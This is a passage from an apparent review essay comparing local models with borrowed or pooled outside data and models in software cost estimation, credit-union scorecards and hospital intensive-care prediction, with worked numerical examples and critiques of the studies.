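Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos (2007), in *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies*, found ten papers comparing pooled and local models, seven of which had independent results. The pooled model was as good as the local one in three of the seven and significantly worse in the other four. Kitchenham and her colleagues called the evidence inconclusive and wrote that pooled models would serve some organisations badly and benefit others.

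MacDonell and Shepperd (2007), in *Comparing local and global software effort estimation models*, reviewed the same question separately. They also found ten studies, of which three favoured pooled models, five favoured local ones and two favoured neither. Both reviews draw on the same small literature, so together they don't provide twice the evidence. Members of both teams later used the two reviews to examine how consistent such reviews are (MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues, in *How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?*).

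*Cross- vs. within-company cost estimation studies revisited* (Mendes, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2014) extended the earlier review to cover 2006 to 2013 but did not settle the question. It found eight more papers with independent and usable results. Three favoured local models, one favoured pooled models, two found no significant difference, and two found a difference in some trials but not in others.

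Counts like these treat "not significantly worse" as "as good", but a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a firm's local model is closer to the truth than the pooled model on 70% of projects. With 14 test projects, a simple test that counts wins needs 12 wins to reach 5% significance, and the local model would get that many only 16% of the time. With the bank's 63 projects, it would pass the test about 90% of the time. The bank's result is therefore reasonable evidence that its own data gave no large advantage, but the same result from a firm with 14 projects would be very weak evidence.

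The reviews also leave out estimates made by a company's own staff. Jørgensen (2007) reviewed 16 studies comparing experts' estimates with those of formal models, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten. They tended to do better when the model had not been calibrated to the organisation using it, and when they knew things about the project that the model left out. A pooled model used without calibration may therefore be no more accurate than a company's own project managers.

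### Why the smallest firms did better alone

Kitchenham and colleagues found one clear pattern in their 2007 review. The local model was significantly more accurate in every study that had fewer than 20 projects from the target company and tested the local model by leave-one-out. In this method, researchers remove one project, fit the model to the rest, estimate the removed project, and repeat this for every project. The pattern runs against the theory, because small firms should gain the most from outside data and small tests should seldom find a significant difference.

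One explanation is that a small firm's projects resemble one another. The break-even size depends on how far a firm's projects stray from its own pattern and how far that pattern lies from other companies'. If projects typically miss the firm's pattern by 40% and the gap to other companies is 30%, a model with three parameters breaks even at about five projects (3 × 0.4²/0.3²). If projects miss by 60% and the gap is 20%, it breaks even at 27. The web developer seems to be the first kind of firm, since its projects were all small and the local formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in their hours. A larger company may have more records simply because it does more kinds of work, and Kitchenham and colleagues warn in their protocol that a large sample from a mixed population is just as messy as a small one.

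The test may also favour the local model. Mendes and Kitchenham had 11 candidate predictors and 14 projects, and they seem to have chosen the two predictors using all 14 before running the leave-one-out test. If so, each held-out project had already influenced the model used to estimate it. Even if all 11 candidates were unrelated to effort and independent of one another, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test. Leave-one-out also ignores time. It estimates the firm's third project using the eleven that came later, when the real firm had only two to learn from. The protocol lists leave-one-out as the worst option in theory, because its error figures are a direct function of those from an ordinary fit to all the data. Still, the gap between errors of 11 and 55 hours is large, and these flaws probably don't account for all of it.

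Chance is a third possibility. If three of the seven independent results came from such small firms, the probability that all three would be among the four favouring local models by chance is 4 in 35, or 11%. Reviewers also look at many features of the studies, so one is likely to match the results by luck. The later papers point the other way. Mendes and colleagues found that the studies with significant differences were the ones with larger local datasets, as one would expect if larger tests detect more differences.

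Mendes and Kitchenham had suggested quality control as the explanation instead. In their tally, the three studies in which pooled models did as well as local ones used carefully checked databases, and the studies in which they did worse did not. But two of those three used the same Finnish database, and the third used the European Space Agency's, on which Maxwell and colleagues had found the local model more accurate. The data sheet by Kitchenham and colleagues records no quality control for the Agency's database, though a summary table in the same document has the entry "partially". The main evidence is therefore the Finnish database, which was carefully checked but also held only business software, so nobody can tell whether the checking or the similarity of the projects made the outside data useful.

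### Converting other companies' estimates

Minku and Yao observed that a pooled model helps a firm directly only if other companies need about the same hours for the same project. Their method, Dycom (Dynamic Cross-company Mapped Model Learning), learns to convert estimates from other companies' models into estimates for the firm. If company A always needs 1.2 times as many hours as company B, A can use B's model by multiplying the model's estimates by 1.2. Learning one factor should take far fewer projects than learning a whole model.

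Dycom first divides the outside projects into bands of high, medium and low productivity and fits a model to each band, because a single factor is more likely to work for a band of similar projects. Each factor starts at 1. When the first local project with known hours arrives, the factor becomes the true hours divided by the band model's estimate. After each later project,

new factor = 0.1 × (true hours ÷ estimate) + 0.9 × old factor.

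Suppose the medium band's model estimates 1,000 hours for the first project, which takes 1,200, so the factor is 1.2. The model estimates 2,000 hours for the next project, which takes 3,000. That ratio is 1.5, so the factor moves to 1.23. If the model then estimates 800 hours for a new project, the adjusted estimate is 984 hours.

Dycom also fits a small local model to the same few projects, and its final estimate is a weighted average of all four models. After each new local project, the model whose estimate was closest keeps its weight, the other weights halve, and Dycom rescales them all to add up to one. If the medium band's model is closest on the first project, it gets 36% of the weight, the other two bands get 18% each, and the local model, which is added at that point, gets 27%. If the medium band's model is closest again on the second project, its share rises to 53%. Unlike partial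 pooling, which sets weights by the number of records, Dycom sets them by the models' recent accuracy.

Minku and Yao compared Dycom with a regression tree, a decision tree that predicts a number, on five datasets. The tree learned from every project the company had finished so far, while Dycom received the true hours of only one project in ten. Both then estimated the next ten projects.

| Target's projects | Outside projects | Local projects Dycom learned from | Average error of the tree | Average error of Dycom |
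|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 from a software developer | 62 | about 15 | 2,441 hours | 2,209 hours |
| 60 from NASA | 63 | 6 | 319 person-months | 162 person-months |
| 119 from one company, after 2000 | 168 | about 12 | 2,753 hours | 2,495 hours |
| 69 from the same company, after 2001 | 224 | about 7 | 3,622 hours | 2,544 hours |
| 187 from the same company, all dates | 826 | about 19 | 3,254 hours | 3,123 hours |

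Dycom's error was lower in all five rows, by 4% to 49%, though the differences in the third and fifth rows were not statistically significant. So it did at least as well with a tenth of the local records. A small software firm might have about six to 19 projects.

The last three rows concern one company, so the evidence covers three organisations. Minku and Yao did not run the band models without their factors, or the tree on the same tenth of the projects, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the conversion and how much from averaging several models. Regression trees are also flexible and may do poorly with few records, and a plain formula with one or two predictors might have been harder to beat. Dycom's estimates were imprecise, with only 19% to 29% of them within 25% of the true effort. On two of the datasets it did considerably worse than the tree for long periods. Minku and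 Yao think the company had probably changed, and with one record in ten Dycom was slow to adjust.

A factor corrects the level of the estimates, much as recalibration does for probabilities. It couldn't have repaired the pooled model for the web developer, because that model left out some of the work that mattered there. The factors can also show a manager how the firm's productivity compares with that of outside projects. Compared with the most productive outside projects, the software developer in the first row needed about twice the hours at the start and about 1.2 times the hours at the end.

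### Keeping only the similar records

A company can also discard outside projects that don't resemble its own, but it needs a way to measure resemblance. Briand and colleagues used a common measure of the distance between two projects. For each numerical fact, they divided the difference between the projects by the largest possible difference and squared the result. For each category, such as the type of application, they counted 0 if the projects matched and 1 if they didn't. The distance is the square root of the average of these values.

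For example, a planned project might have 300 function points, in a database where sizes run from 100 to 1,100. An outside project with 500 function points, the same platform and a different application type is at a distance of √((0.04 + 0 + 1)/3), or 0.59. Another outside project matches on platform and type but has 900 function points. Its distance is 0.35, so it counts as the better match even though it is three times as large as the planned project. Briand and colleagues suspected that giving every fact equal influence was one reason for their poor results with this method. When they estimated each bank project from the single most similar outside project, the median error was 61%, compared with 47% for regression on all the outside projects.

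The web developer's results were better. Averaging the effort of the two most similar outside projects gave an average error of 35.4 hours, compared with 55.4 for the pooled regression, but with 14 projects the difference was not significant. Averaging was also less accurate than predicting 25.5 hours for every project.

Filtering before training may work better than copying one or two projects. Minku and Yao describe an experiment in which another group used a tree-based filter to remove projects likely to produce poor estimates. Models trained only on other types of project, or on other centres of the same company, then did about as well as models trained on the same type or centre. But centres of one company share management and habits, so the result may not carry over to separate companies.

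Programmers face a similar choice when they want to predict which parts of a program contain faults, so that testers can inspect those parts first. Here each module of code is a record, described by measurements such as its length and number of branches, and one project can supply hundreds of them. A new firm has no history of which modules turned out to be faulty, but it can still filter outside data without one. For each of its own modules, it finds, say, the ten outside modules with the closest measurements, and it trains only on those. Filtering can correct for covariate shift by removing kinds of code that the firm doesn't write. But the firm can't tell from filtering whether similar code is as likely to fail at the new firm as at the outside ones, which also depends on how carefully each firm tests.

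Another study that Minku and Yao describe grouped the firm's own records and outside ones into clusters of similar cases. For each cluster, the researchers learned rules from the neighbouring cluster with the fewest faults. Rules learned from the outside records in that neighbouring cluster worked better than rules learned from the firm's own records there. Minku and Yao suspect that the firm's share of each cluster was too small to learn from.

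## Credit unions: a shared scorecard or one's own

Lenders have many more records than software companies, but most of the records look alike because most borrowers repay. A credit union, a cooperative that lends to its own members, might make 600 loans a year and have 18 defaults if 3% of the borrowers default. Overstreet and Bradley (1996), in *Applicability of generic linear scoring models in the US credit-union environment*, wrote that most American credit unions still used no scoring model because they had too few loans and too little money to build one.

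The usual model is a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each characteristic, such as owning a home or having held the same job for five years. The lender approves everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. The points come from past loans. Suppose 60% of the borrowers who repaid owned a home, but only 30% of those who defaulted did. The natural logarithm of 0.6/0.3 is 0.69, which lenders call the weight of evidence for owning a home. For not owning one, it is the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.7, or −0.56. A logistic regression then sets how much each characteristic counts, and the lender rescales the results into points.

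With only 18 defaulters, a difference of two people can change these figures a lot. If five of the defaulters own a home, the weight of evidence for owning one is 0.77, but if seven do, it is 0.43. Under the old rule of ten events per predictor, a scorecard with ten characteristics needs 100 defaults, which would take this credit union more than five years to collect. The credit union also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

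Even large lenders can have too few defaults to work with. In *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, Andreeva, Ansell and Crook had data on more than 300,000 applications for one retail card. They counted a customer as bad after two months of missed payments because the more usual three months left too few bad accounts.

Lenders call a scorecard built from their own loans "custom" and one built from other lenders' loans "generic". A custom card is a local model, and a generic card is a borrowed or pooled one.

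### Ten credit unions in the American Southeast

In *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models*, Overstreet, Bradley and Kemp (1992) tested whether credit unions could do without custom scorecards. Between 1984 and 1988 they built a scoring model for each of ten credit unions in the southeastern United States. They used a stepwise procedure to pick the useful characteristics and discriminant analysis (a method that finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups) to set their weights.

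They then made a generic model from five of the ten by taking a weighted average of the coefficients. If the five models gave home ownership 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 points and counted equally, the generic model would give it 12. The credit unions had to share only their finished models, not their loan records. Overstreet and colleagues tested the generic model at the other five credit unions, against models built from those credit unions' own loans. At all five, it performed very close to the custom model.

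The five credit unions were the same kind of lender in one part of the country, so their data was highly relevant, and there were enough of them for some individual errors to cancel in the average. Overstreet and Bradley later acknowledged that the sample was dated and lacked complete records from credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing histories from many lenders. They gathered better data between 1988 and 1991 and reported that it strengthened the earlier result.

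### Why different weights give similar decisions

Overstreet and colleagues explained their result by the flat-maximum effect: a weighted sum predicts nearly as well with weights close to the best ones as with the best ones themselves. Researchers had mostly treated the effect as a nuisance, since it makes it hard to show that one scoring model is better than another. Overstreet and colleagues followed two psychologists, Lovie and Lovie, who saw a benefit in it, because a cheap model may do nearly as well as an expensive one.

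Suppose a credit union's own card gives 50 points for a clean repayment record, 25 for a long time in the same job and 15 for owning a home. A shared card gives 35, 30 and 20.

| What the applicant has | Own card | Shared card |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, long job, home | 90 | 85 |
| Clean record, long job | 75 | 65 |
| Clean record, home | 65 | 55 |
| Clean record only | 50 | 35 |
| Long job, home | 40 | 50 |
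| Long job only | 25 | 30 |
| Home only | 15 | 20 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

The shared card gives 30% fewer points for a clean record and a third more for a home than the credit union's own card, but it reverses the order of only one of the 28 possible pairs of rows, ranking applicants with a long job and a home above those with only a clean record. Most other pairs keep their order under any sensible weights. For example, someone with a clean record and a home will always outrank someone with only a home.

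The effect protects the ranking of applicants but not the level of their scores. If the credit union kept a cut-off of 60 points when it switched to the shared card, it would start refusing applicants with a clean record and a home, who score 65 on its own card and 55 on the shared one. It would have to lower the cut-off to 55 to make the same decisions as before.

The loss in AUROC from using imperfect weights can also be calculated. Suppose three unrelated characteristics each have a bell-shaped distribution of the same width, and their best weights, in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, give an AUROC of 0.75. Equal weights give 0.73, and leaving out the weakest characteristic gives 0.74. If the strongest characteristic's weight has the right size but the wrong sign, the AUROC falls to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the characteristics instead have correlations of 0.3 with one another,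 and the best weights and their AUROC are unchanged, equal weights give 0.74.

The break-even formulas measured how far apart two models are by the difference in their weights. But models with very different weights can rank almost equally well, so a borrowed scorecard may stay competitive for longer than those formulas suggest. The wrong-sign case is closer to what happened with emotional control at the three Mexican employers.

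Very different nonlinear models can also predict about equally well. *Developing Broad based Credit Scores to Balance Many Objectives* (2024), a paper from the score developers' side, links this "Rashomon effect" to the flat maximum.

### Catching the bad loans

Desai, Overstreet and Crook (1996) found a less favourable result when they compared generic and custom models at three credit unions, using discriminant analysis, logistic regression and neural networks. The generic models did worse than the custom ones, especially at identifying bad loans.

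Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose 15 of 100 loans go bad. A custom model flags 16 loans, eight of which are bad, and a generic one flags eight, four of which are bad. Both classify 85 loans correctly, but the generic model catches half as many of the bad ones. A default usually costs a lender much more than a good loan earns, so the custom model would usually serve the lender much better. The choice of measure also affected comparisons among the custom models. Neural networks looked promising when Desai and colleagues counted only correctly classified bad loans, but logistic regression was comparable when they counted good and bad loans together.

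The three credit unions also differed significantly from one another. Desai and colleagues tried a modular neural network, which combines several smaller networks so that each can specialise, but it could not handle the differences. In a follow-up, *Credit Scoring Models in the Credit Union Environment Using Neural Networks* (1997), the newer techniques did not significantly outperform the conventional ones, possibly because the data had no important nonlinear patterns that held consistently.

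Andreeva and colleagues list the 1992 and 1996 papers by Overstreet and his co-authors among published tests showing that custom models are superior, but Overstreet and colleagues presented the same work as a case for generic models. Both readings are possible if the generic model was slightly worse and much cheaper. A lender that can afford a custom card may care about the small difference in performance, but a credit union with 18 defaults a year may not be able to build a custom card that performs better than the generic one.

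### One card for three countries

Andreeva and colleagues tested a shared model on far more data. A credit-scoring consultancy gave them records of the same retail card in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The records had 16 characteristics in common across the three countries, including age, marital status, type of employer and the price of the goods. The researchers trained on 70% of the accepted customers and tested on the other 30%. They fitted one model to all three countries and two models for each country, one using the 16 shared characteristics and the other using every characteristic available there.

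| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, 16 characteristics | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| Shared model that also knows the country | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| National model, same 16 characteristics | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National model, all available characteristics | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Giving each country its own weights raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.008. Adding the characteristics that the countries did not share raised it by another 0.015 in Belgium, 0.020 in the Netherlands and 0.050 in Germany. The German model gained 23 variables, eight of them from credit bureaus. A lender with useful data missing from the shared scorecard may therefore gain more from adding that data than from recalculating the weights.

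The national models were also trained on thousands of bad accounts, about 2,200 in the Belgian data alone. If that many produced an improvement of only 0.006, a lender with 100 bad accounts would probably do worse with its own weights than with the shared ones. But the three countries are neighbours with similar economies, and Andreeva and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for, say, Ireland and Italy. In an earlier study they cite, a European scorecard predicted less well than national cards, which predicted less well than cards for individual portfolios.

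They also counted how many bad accounts each model caught at particular cut-offs, and concluded that the shared model often caught more. The evidence for that is weak. At some cut-offs, the shared model caught more bad accounts only because it rejected more people. At others, its lead depends on Belgian figures that contradict each other. When the Belgian model rejected 667 good customers it caught 256 bad ones, but when it rejected 694 good customers it supposedly caught only 118. With the same scorecard, rejecting more people can't catch fewer bad accounts. At two further cut-offs, where both approaches rejected the same number of good customers, the national models caught 56 and 71 more of the 6,881 bad accounts, or about 1%.

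### The people for whom the choice of card matters

The shared and national models made the same decision for 92.3% of Belgian customers, 94.5% of Dutch ones and 94.4% of German ones. They would have agreed on most customers anyway, because at this cut-off both accepted nearly nine in ten people. The Belgian model rejected 923 people. The shared model would have accepted about 300 of them, a third, and rejected about 300 others instead. About a quarter of the people rejected would have been different in Germany, and a fifth in the Netherlands.

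Andreeva and colleagues describe the Belgians who were affected.

| | All Belgian customers | Accepted only by the shared model | Accepted only by the national model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 37 | 29 | 25 |
| Single | 27% | 45% | 64% |
| Living with parents | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| Renting a flat | 19% | 29% | 17% |
| Divorced | 13% | 17% | 7% |
| Working in industry | 19% | 28% | 16% |
| Self-employed | 4% | 7% | 12% |

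Both groups are younger than the average customer, so they are probably near the cut-off, where a few points decide the outcome. A single, self-employed 25-year-old living with parents would do better under the Belgian card, while a divorced factory worker in a rented flat would do better under the shared one.

Switching from the shared scorecard to national ones would have denied credit to about 1,600 people across the three countries and given it to another 1,600, but would have caught only 31 more bad accounts. The two groups were almost equally risky to the lender, but the choice of scorecard decided whether these applicants got credit. Andreeva and colleagues also note that a model may be legal in one country and illegal in another, and that anti-discrimination law could be read as allowing only a single model for all nationalities.

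### Credit scores today

In the United States, the most familiar generic model is the ready-made credit score that lenders buy. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, compared one with purpose-built models. They work with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two large banks funded the study. Before the researchers removed unsuitable records, the data covered about 750,000 people who had opened a new credit account in 2018 or 2019. The models predicted serious default within 12 months.

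The off-the-shelf score had an AUROC of 0.8662, and a logistic regression that Zhao and Cochran fitted to detailed credit bureau data from the same population had 0.8653. A lender that approved people up to a 3% risk of default would approve about 65% using either. The traditional custom model was therefore no better than the off-the-shelf score, even though it was fitted to far more records than any small lender has. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, reached 0.8831 on the same bureau data, but Zhao and Cochran point out that small lenders may lack the data or computing power for such models.

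Adding information that the score lacked also helped, as it had in the three countries. Records of people's bank accounts raised AUROC by 0.0042 when added to the credit score with logistic regression. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025) found a larger gain in about 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders. The basic model in that study used the owner's credit score, the age of the business and a few other facts. Adding bank-statement data, such as balances and overdrawn days, raised its AUROC by 0.011 overall and by 0.023 for young businesses whose owners had low credit scores. A lender that serves many people with short or poor credit histories may therefore have more reason to add its own information to a bought score.

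Neither study used a small lender's own loans. Zhao and Cochran's sample also leans towards people with good scores and higher incomes, so a credit union with a very different membership could get different results. Besides a shared score, a small lender can use a model pretrained on other tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), such models outperformed conventional methods by the most when credit data were scarce.

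The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes it as sound practice to validate a vendor's model and to keep comparing its predictions with what happens. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Credit unions have a separate supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in May 2025 that the NCUA's guidance on models lacked detail and that the NCUA has no authority to examine the technology companies on which credit unions increasingly rely. According to the NCUA's *Board Action Bulletin*, the agency reviewed its guidance and concluded that focusing on model risk alone would not give credit unions timely advice for every use of AI. A credit union that buys a scorecard therefore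 has to check it largely against its own loans, and at 18 defaults a year that evidence builds up slowly.

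## Hospitals with few patients: how much local data overtakes an outside model

The studies of software companies and credit unions compared local and outside models using however many records each organisation had. To find how much local data a local model needs to match an outside one, researchers need an organisation with plenty of records. They hold back most of the records, train the local model on the rest, and see how the comparison changes as they add records back. Large hospitals suit this well because their intensive care units take much the same measurements of thousands of patients and record what happened to each one.

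Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, ran such an experiment with the university hospital in Dresden, Germany. The hospital had records of about 25,000 patients from its surgical intensive care units, covering 2004 to 2023. The outside data came from MIMIC-IV, a widely used medical research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The researchers chose 28 facts that both hospitals record routinely, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. They left out drugs and reasons for admission, which vary more from hospital to hospital. The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. In Dresden 5.7% of patients died there, and in Boston 7.3% did.

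The researchers trained local models on 250 Dresden stays, then on 500, and so on up to 16,000. At each size, they also trained a pooled model on the same Dresden stays plus 55,832 from Boston. They tested both models on other Dresden patients. The table gives the number of Dresden stays after which the local model stayed ahead. Its last two columns follow from Dresden's death rate and its average of about 1,250 patients a year.

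| Kind of model | Break-even size | Deaths among these stays | Time Dresden needs to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 stays | about 29 | 5 months |
| Additive model | 1,250 stays | about 71 | 1 year |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 stays | about 242 | 3 years and 5 months |

A logistic regression gives each fact a single weight, so it can only treat a higher heart rate as steadily better or steadily worse. The additive model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results. Its curve for heart rate was lowest at 70 to 80 beats per minute and rose on both sides. Boosted trees can also combine facts, such as by treating low blood pressure as more dangerous in old patients than in young ones.

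The more flexible a model is, the fewer deaths it has for learning each part. For example, splitting patients in two by age, by blood pressure and by lactate, a blood value that often rises in severe illness, makes eight groups. With 500 stays, each group has fewer than four deaths on average, and with 4,250 stays it has about 30. The Boston data contained roughly 4,100 deaths, enough to learn many such combinations, so the boosted trees benefited from these data for longest. The order also agrees with the theoretical break-even size, which grows with the number of parameters.

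### How far to trust the three numbers

A local model that has passed its break-even size isn't necessarily a good one. With 29 deaths and 28 predictors, Dresden has about one death per predictor, a tenth of what the old rule of thumb requires, and predictions for individual patients could still change a lot if the model were trained on a different 500 stays. The local regression has only caught up with a pooled one dominated by Boston's patients, since Dresden's make up just 0.9% of the combined data at that size. A method that gave Dresden's patients more weight, or that adjusted a finished Boston model to them, might have stayed ahead for longer.

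Each break-even size also compares a local model with a pooled model of the same kind, but a hospital can choose between a local model of one kind and a pooled model of another. Bohlen and colleagues advise logistic regression for hospitals with roughly 250 to 2,000 stays, additive models for 500 to 3,000 and boosted trees from about 4,500. They recommend outside data only for hospitals with hardly any local records. But adding the Boston stays substantially raised the starting level of all three kinds. A hospital with 600 stays might therefore do better with a pooled additive model than with its own logistic regression, even though it has passed the break-even size for regression.

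The main limitation is that the numbers come from one pair of hospitals, so they can't show whether the gap between Dresden and Boston is typical. In theory the break-even size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between source and target, so a source half as far from Dresden as Boston is would raise it from 500 stays to 2,000. Dresden is also a large university hospital with most of its records hidden, and a hospital that really admits 250 patients a year to intensive care may treat different illnesses.

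### Moving a model without any local stays

The same researchers tested zero-shot use in both directions. They measured how far each model's AUROC fell below its score where it was trained, for six kinds of model and three outcomes. An AUROC point is 0.01.

| Outcome | Best local AUROC in Dresden | Points lost from Boston to Dresden | Points lost from Dresden to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the unit | 0.897 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 12 |
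| Stay of seven days or more | 0.737 | 15 to 20 | 1 to 9 |
| Return to the unit within 72 hours | 0.642 | 4 to 9 | 1 to 10 |

Logistic regression usually lost the least performance when moved to a new hospital, while neural networks and boosted trees lost the most. For predicting death, the additive model did best at the new hospital in both directions of transfer, because it scored higher than logistic regression at the hospital where it was trained and didn't lose much more.

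The drop in AUROC is a poor guide without the starting value. Boston's boosted trees predicted readmission with an AUROC of only 0.646 in Boston. In Dresden this fell nine points to 0.554, which is close to guessing, although Bohlen and colleagues call readmission the most stable outcome. For long stays, the trees' AUROC fell from 0.784 to 0.583, while Dresden's best local model reached 0.737.

Models that predict long stays lost much more performance going from Boston to Dresden than from Dresden to Boston. Stays of a week or more made up 14.3% of the Boston records and 9.2% of Dresden's, and the researchers suspect that the two hospitals differ in how they decide when a patient leaves. That could explain the loss in Dresden, since a model can't learn Dresden's discharge habits from Boston's patients, but it doesn't explain why Dresden's models lost so little in Boston.

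### Oxygen and albumin

To find out why the models for death lost accuracy, Bohlen and colleagues plotted how predicted risk changed with each input in models from the two hospitals. The clearest mismatch was in the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes. Dresden probably enters 21%, the share in ordinary air, for patients who aren't on a ventilator. The value was missing for 46% of stays in Boston and 1% in Dresden, and the average was 55% in Boston and 31% in Dresden. Boston's models predicted higher risk for patients breathing less oxygen, while Dresden's predicted lower risk. A Boston model used in Dresden would therefore predict higher risk for patients who were breathing without help.

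A hospital can correct that kind of mismatch once it knows about it, but the mismatch for albumin, a blood protein, is harder to correct. Albumin values were distributed similarly in both hospitals, but higher albumin predicted fewer deaths in Boston's models, as in the medical literature, and more deaths in Dresden's. The researchers suspect that something specific to one dataset distorts the relationship, but they don't identify it. Albumin values were missing for 73% of stays in Boston and 29% in Dresden, so the hospitals may also be choosing different patients to test.

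Other patterns were similar at both hospitals. Models from each gave the lowest risk to patients with a blood carbon dioxide pressure of around 40 mmHg, which is within the normal range, and the link between heart rate and risk was also closely matched.

The usual check on the mix of patients did not reveal the problem, because the ranges of the 28 facts overlapped by more than 90%. That much overlap normally suggests that a model will transfer, but some values meant different things for the patient. A small hospital can draw the same curves for a model it wants to borrow without seeing the records used to train it, and can ask its doctors whether the curves make sense.

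The curves don't fully explain the loss in performance. Simple and flexible models followed the same trends, including the wrong ones for oxygen and albumin, but the flexible models lost more. Bohlen and colleagues think the flexible models also pick up faint patterns that exist only at one hospital.

### Five ways to use another hospital's sepsis records

Besides pooling data or using an outside model zero-shot, a hospital can adjust the outside model. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared a wider set of options for predicting sepsis six hours ahead. They used 216,536 intensive care stays, about 10,800 of them with sepsis, from a Swiss hospital database, the Boston database and a database combining 208 American hospitals. Their models were three types of neural network, which used 48 measurements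 that change over time, such as heart rate and laboratory values.

| Strategy | What the hospital does | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Applies the outside model unchanged | The model |
| Continued training | Trains the outside model further on its own stays | The model |
| Domain adaptation | Trains on both sets of stays and makes the network represent them alike | The records |
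| Pooling | Merges both sets of stays and trains on the result | The records |
| Local training | Trains from scratch on its own stays | Nothing |

Tranchellini and colleagues tried two ways of continuing to train the outside model. Their "fine-tuning" changes only the last layers of the network, while their "retraining" starts from the outside model's weights and changes all the layers. Both count as fine-tuning in the wider sense.

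Domain adaptation minimises

error on source + error on target + λ × distance,

where the distance measures how differently the network's inner layers represent the patients of the two hospitals, and λ sets how much that counts. In each round of training, the researchers repeated the smaller dataset until it was as large as the other, so a small target wasn't swamped as it is in simple pooling. That repetition may account for part of the method's success.

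They gave the networks between 5% and 100% of the target's training stays and grouped the results by number of stays. Up to 8,000 stays, retraining did best on average, followed by pooling. Between 8,000 and 32,000, domain adaptation did best. Above 32,000, pooling had the best AUROC, while local training was best on a measure that depends more on how many alarms are correct. Changing only the last layers, the usual choice in earlier research, did consistently worse than retraining, domain adaptation or pooling. This is probably because the early layers turn raw measurements into patterns, and the last layers can't correct a pattern based on a measurement that has a different meaning in the target's data.

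The order of the leading methods is less certain. For medium-sized targets, the 2025 preprint *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* reports AUROCs of 0.720 for one form of domain adaptation, 0.719 for retraining and 0.712 for pooling. A hospital that can obtain a finished model but not the records it was trained on would therefore get almost the same AUROC from retraining as from the best of these methods.

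The study also shows how much data a hospital needs before a network trained on its own patients outperforms an outside network used unchanged. The scores below are AUROCs for the type of network that transferred best overall.

| Target (training stays) | Source | Outside network unchanged | Local, 5% of stays | Local, 10% | Local, 20% | Local, 50% | Local, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
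| Swiss hospital (24,055) | 208 US hospitals | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| Boston hospital (51,373) | Swiss hospital | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| 208 US hospitals (99,963) | Swiss hospital | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

The local network overtook the outside model somewhere between 4,800 and 12,000 stays at the Swiss hospital, and between 2,600 and 5,100 at the Boston hospital. For the group of 208 hospitals, it was already ahead at 5,000 stays, the smallest size tested. The Swiss test set had only 170 patients with sepsis, so differences of one or two points there may be due to chance.

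At the Swiss hospital, a network trained on the 208 hospitals scored 0.689 and one trained on the Boston hospital scored 0.676. With another type of network, the Boston source was slightly better (0.655 against 0.647). The larger source was also the more varied one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size.

### What "small" means in the two studies

Tranchellini and colleagues recommend outside models for small targets, and Bohlen and colleagues recommend local ones. They disagree partly because of how they use the word "small". In the sepsis study, a small target has up to 8,000 stays, a range that includes all three Dresden break-even sizes. The smallest target the researchers tested had about 1,200 stays, 76 of them with sepsis. They didn't test the range in which Dresden's logistic regression overtook the pooled one.

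They also tested only neural networks, which need more local data than an additive model. A local network needs several thousand stays to beat an unchanged outside one, which fits the Dresden figure of 4,250 for boosted trees reasonably well, although the outcomes and comparisons differ.

Better ways of borrowing make the break-even size much larger. Retraining the network in the table beat local training at nearly every size, including the largest. Another network, *PULSE-ICU* (2025), gave a similar result after pretraining on the Boston database and further training on three other intensive care databases. In two of the three, further training on 30% of the data beat training the same kind of network from scratch on all of it. The exception was the database of 208 hospitals. Without further training, the network had an average AUROC of only about 0.65.

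Each of these experiments compares a flexible network trained with outside data to the same network trained without it. None of the three tests whether a retrained network beats a plain logistic regression on the hospital's own patients, which a hospital with 600 stays would want to know. Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use domain adaptation to combine another hospital's data with about 1,000 of its own cases and get a model nearly as good as one built on years of local records. But their ranking supports that method most clearly for hospitals with at least 8,000 stays.

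### Outcomes that depend on the hospital

Death is the same outcome in Dresden and Boston, but length of stay depends partly on the hospital's decisions. The Dynamic Criticality Index, a set of four neural networks, predicts an outcome that depends on those decisions even more. It predicts whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward between six and 30 hours later. Its developers trained it on records from many hospitals, and it had AUROCs of about 0.95 on other patients from the same database.

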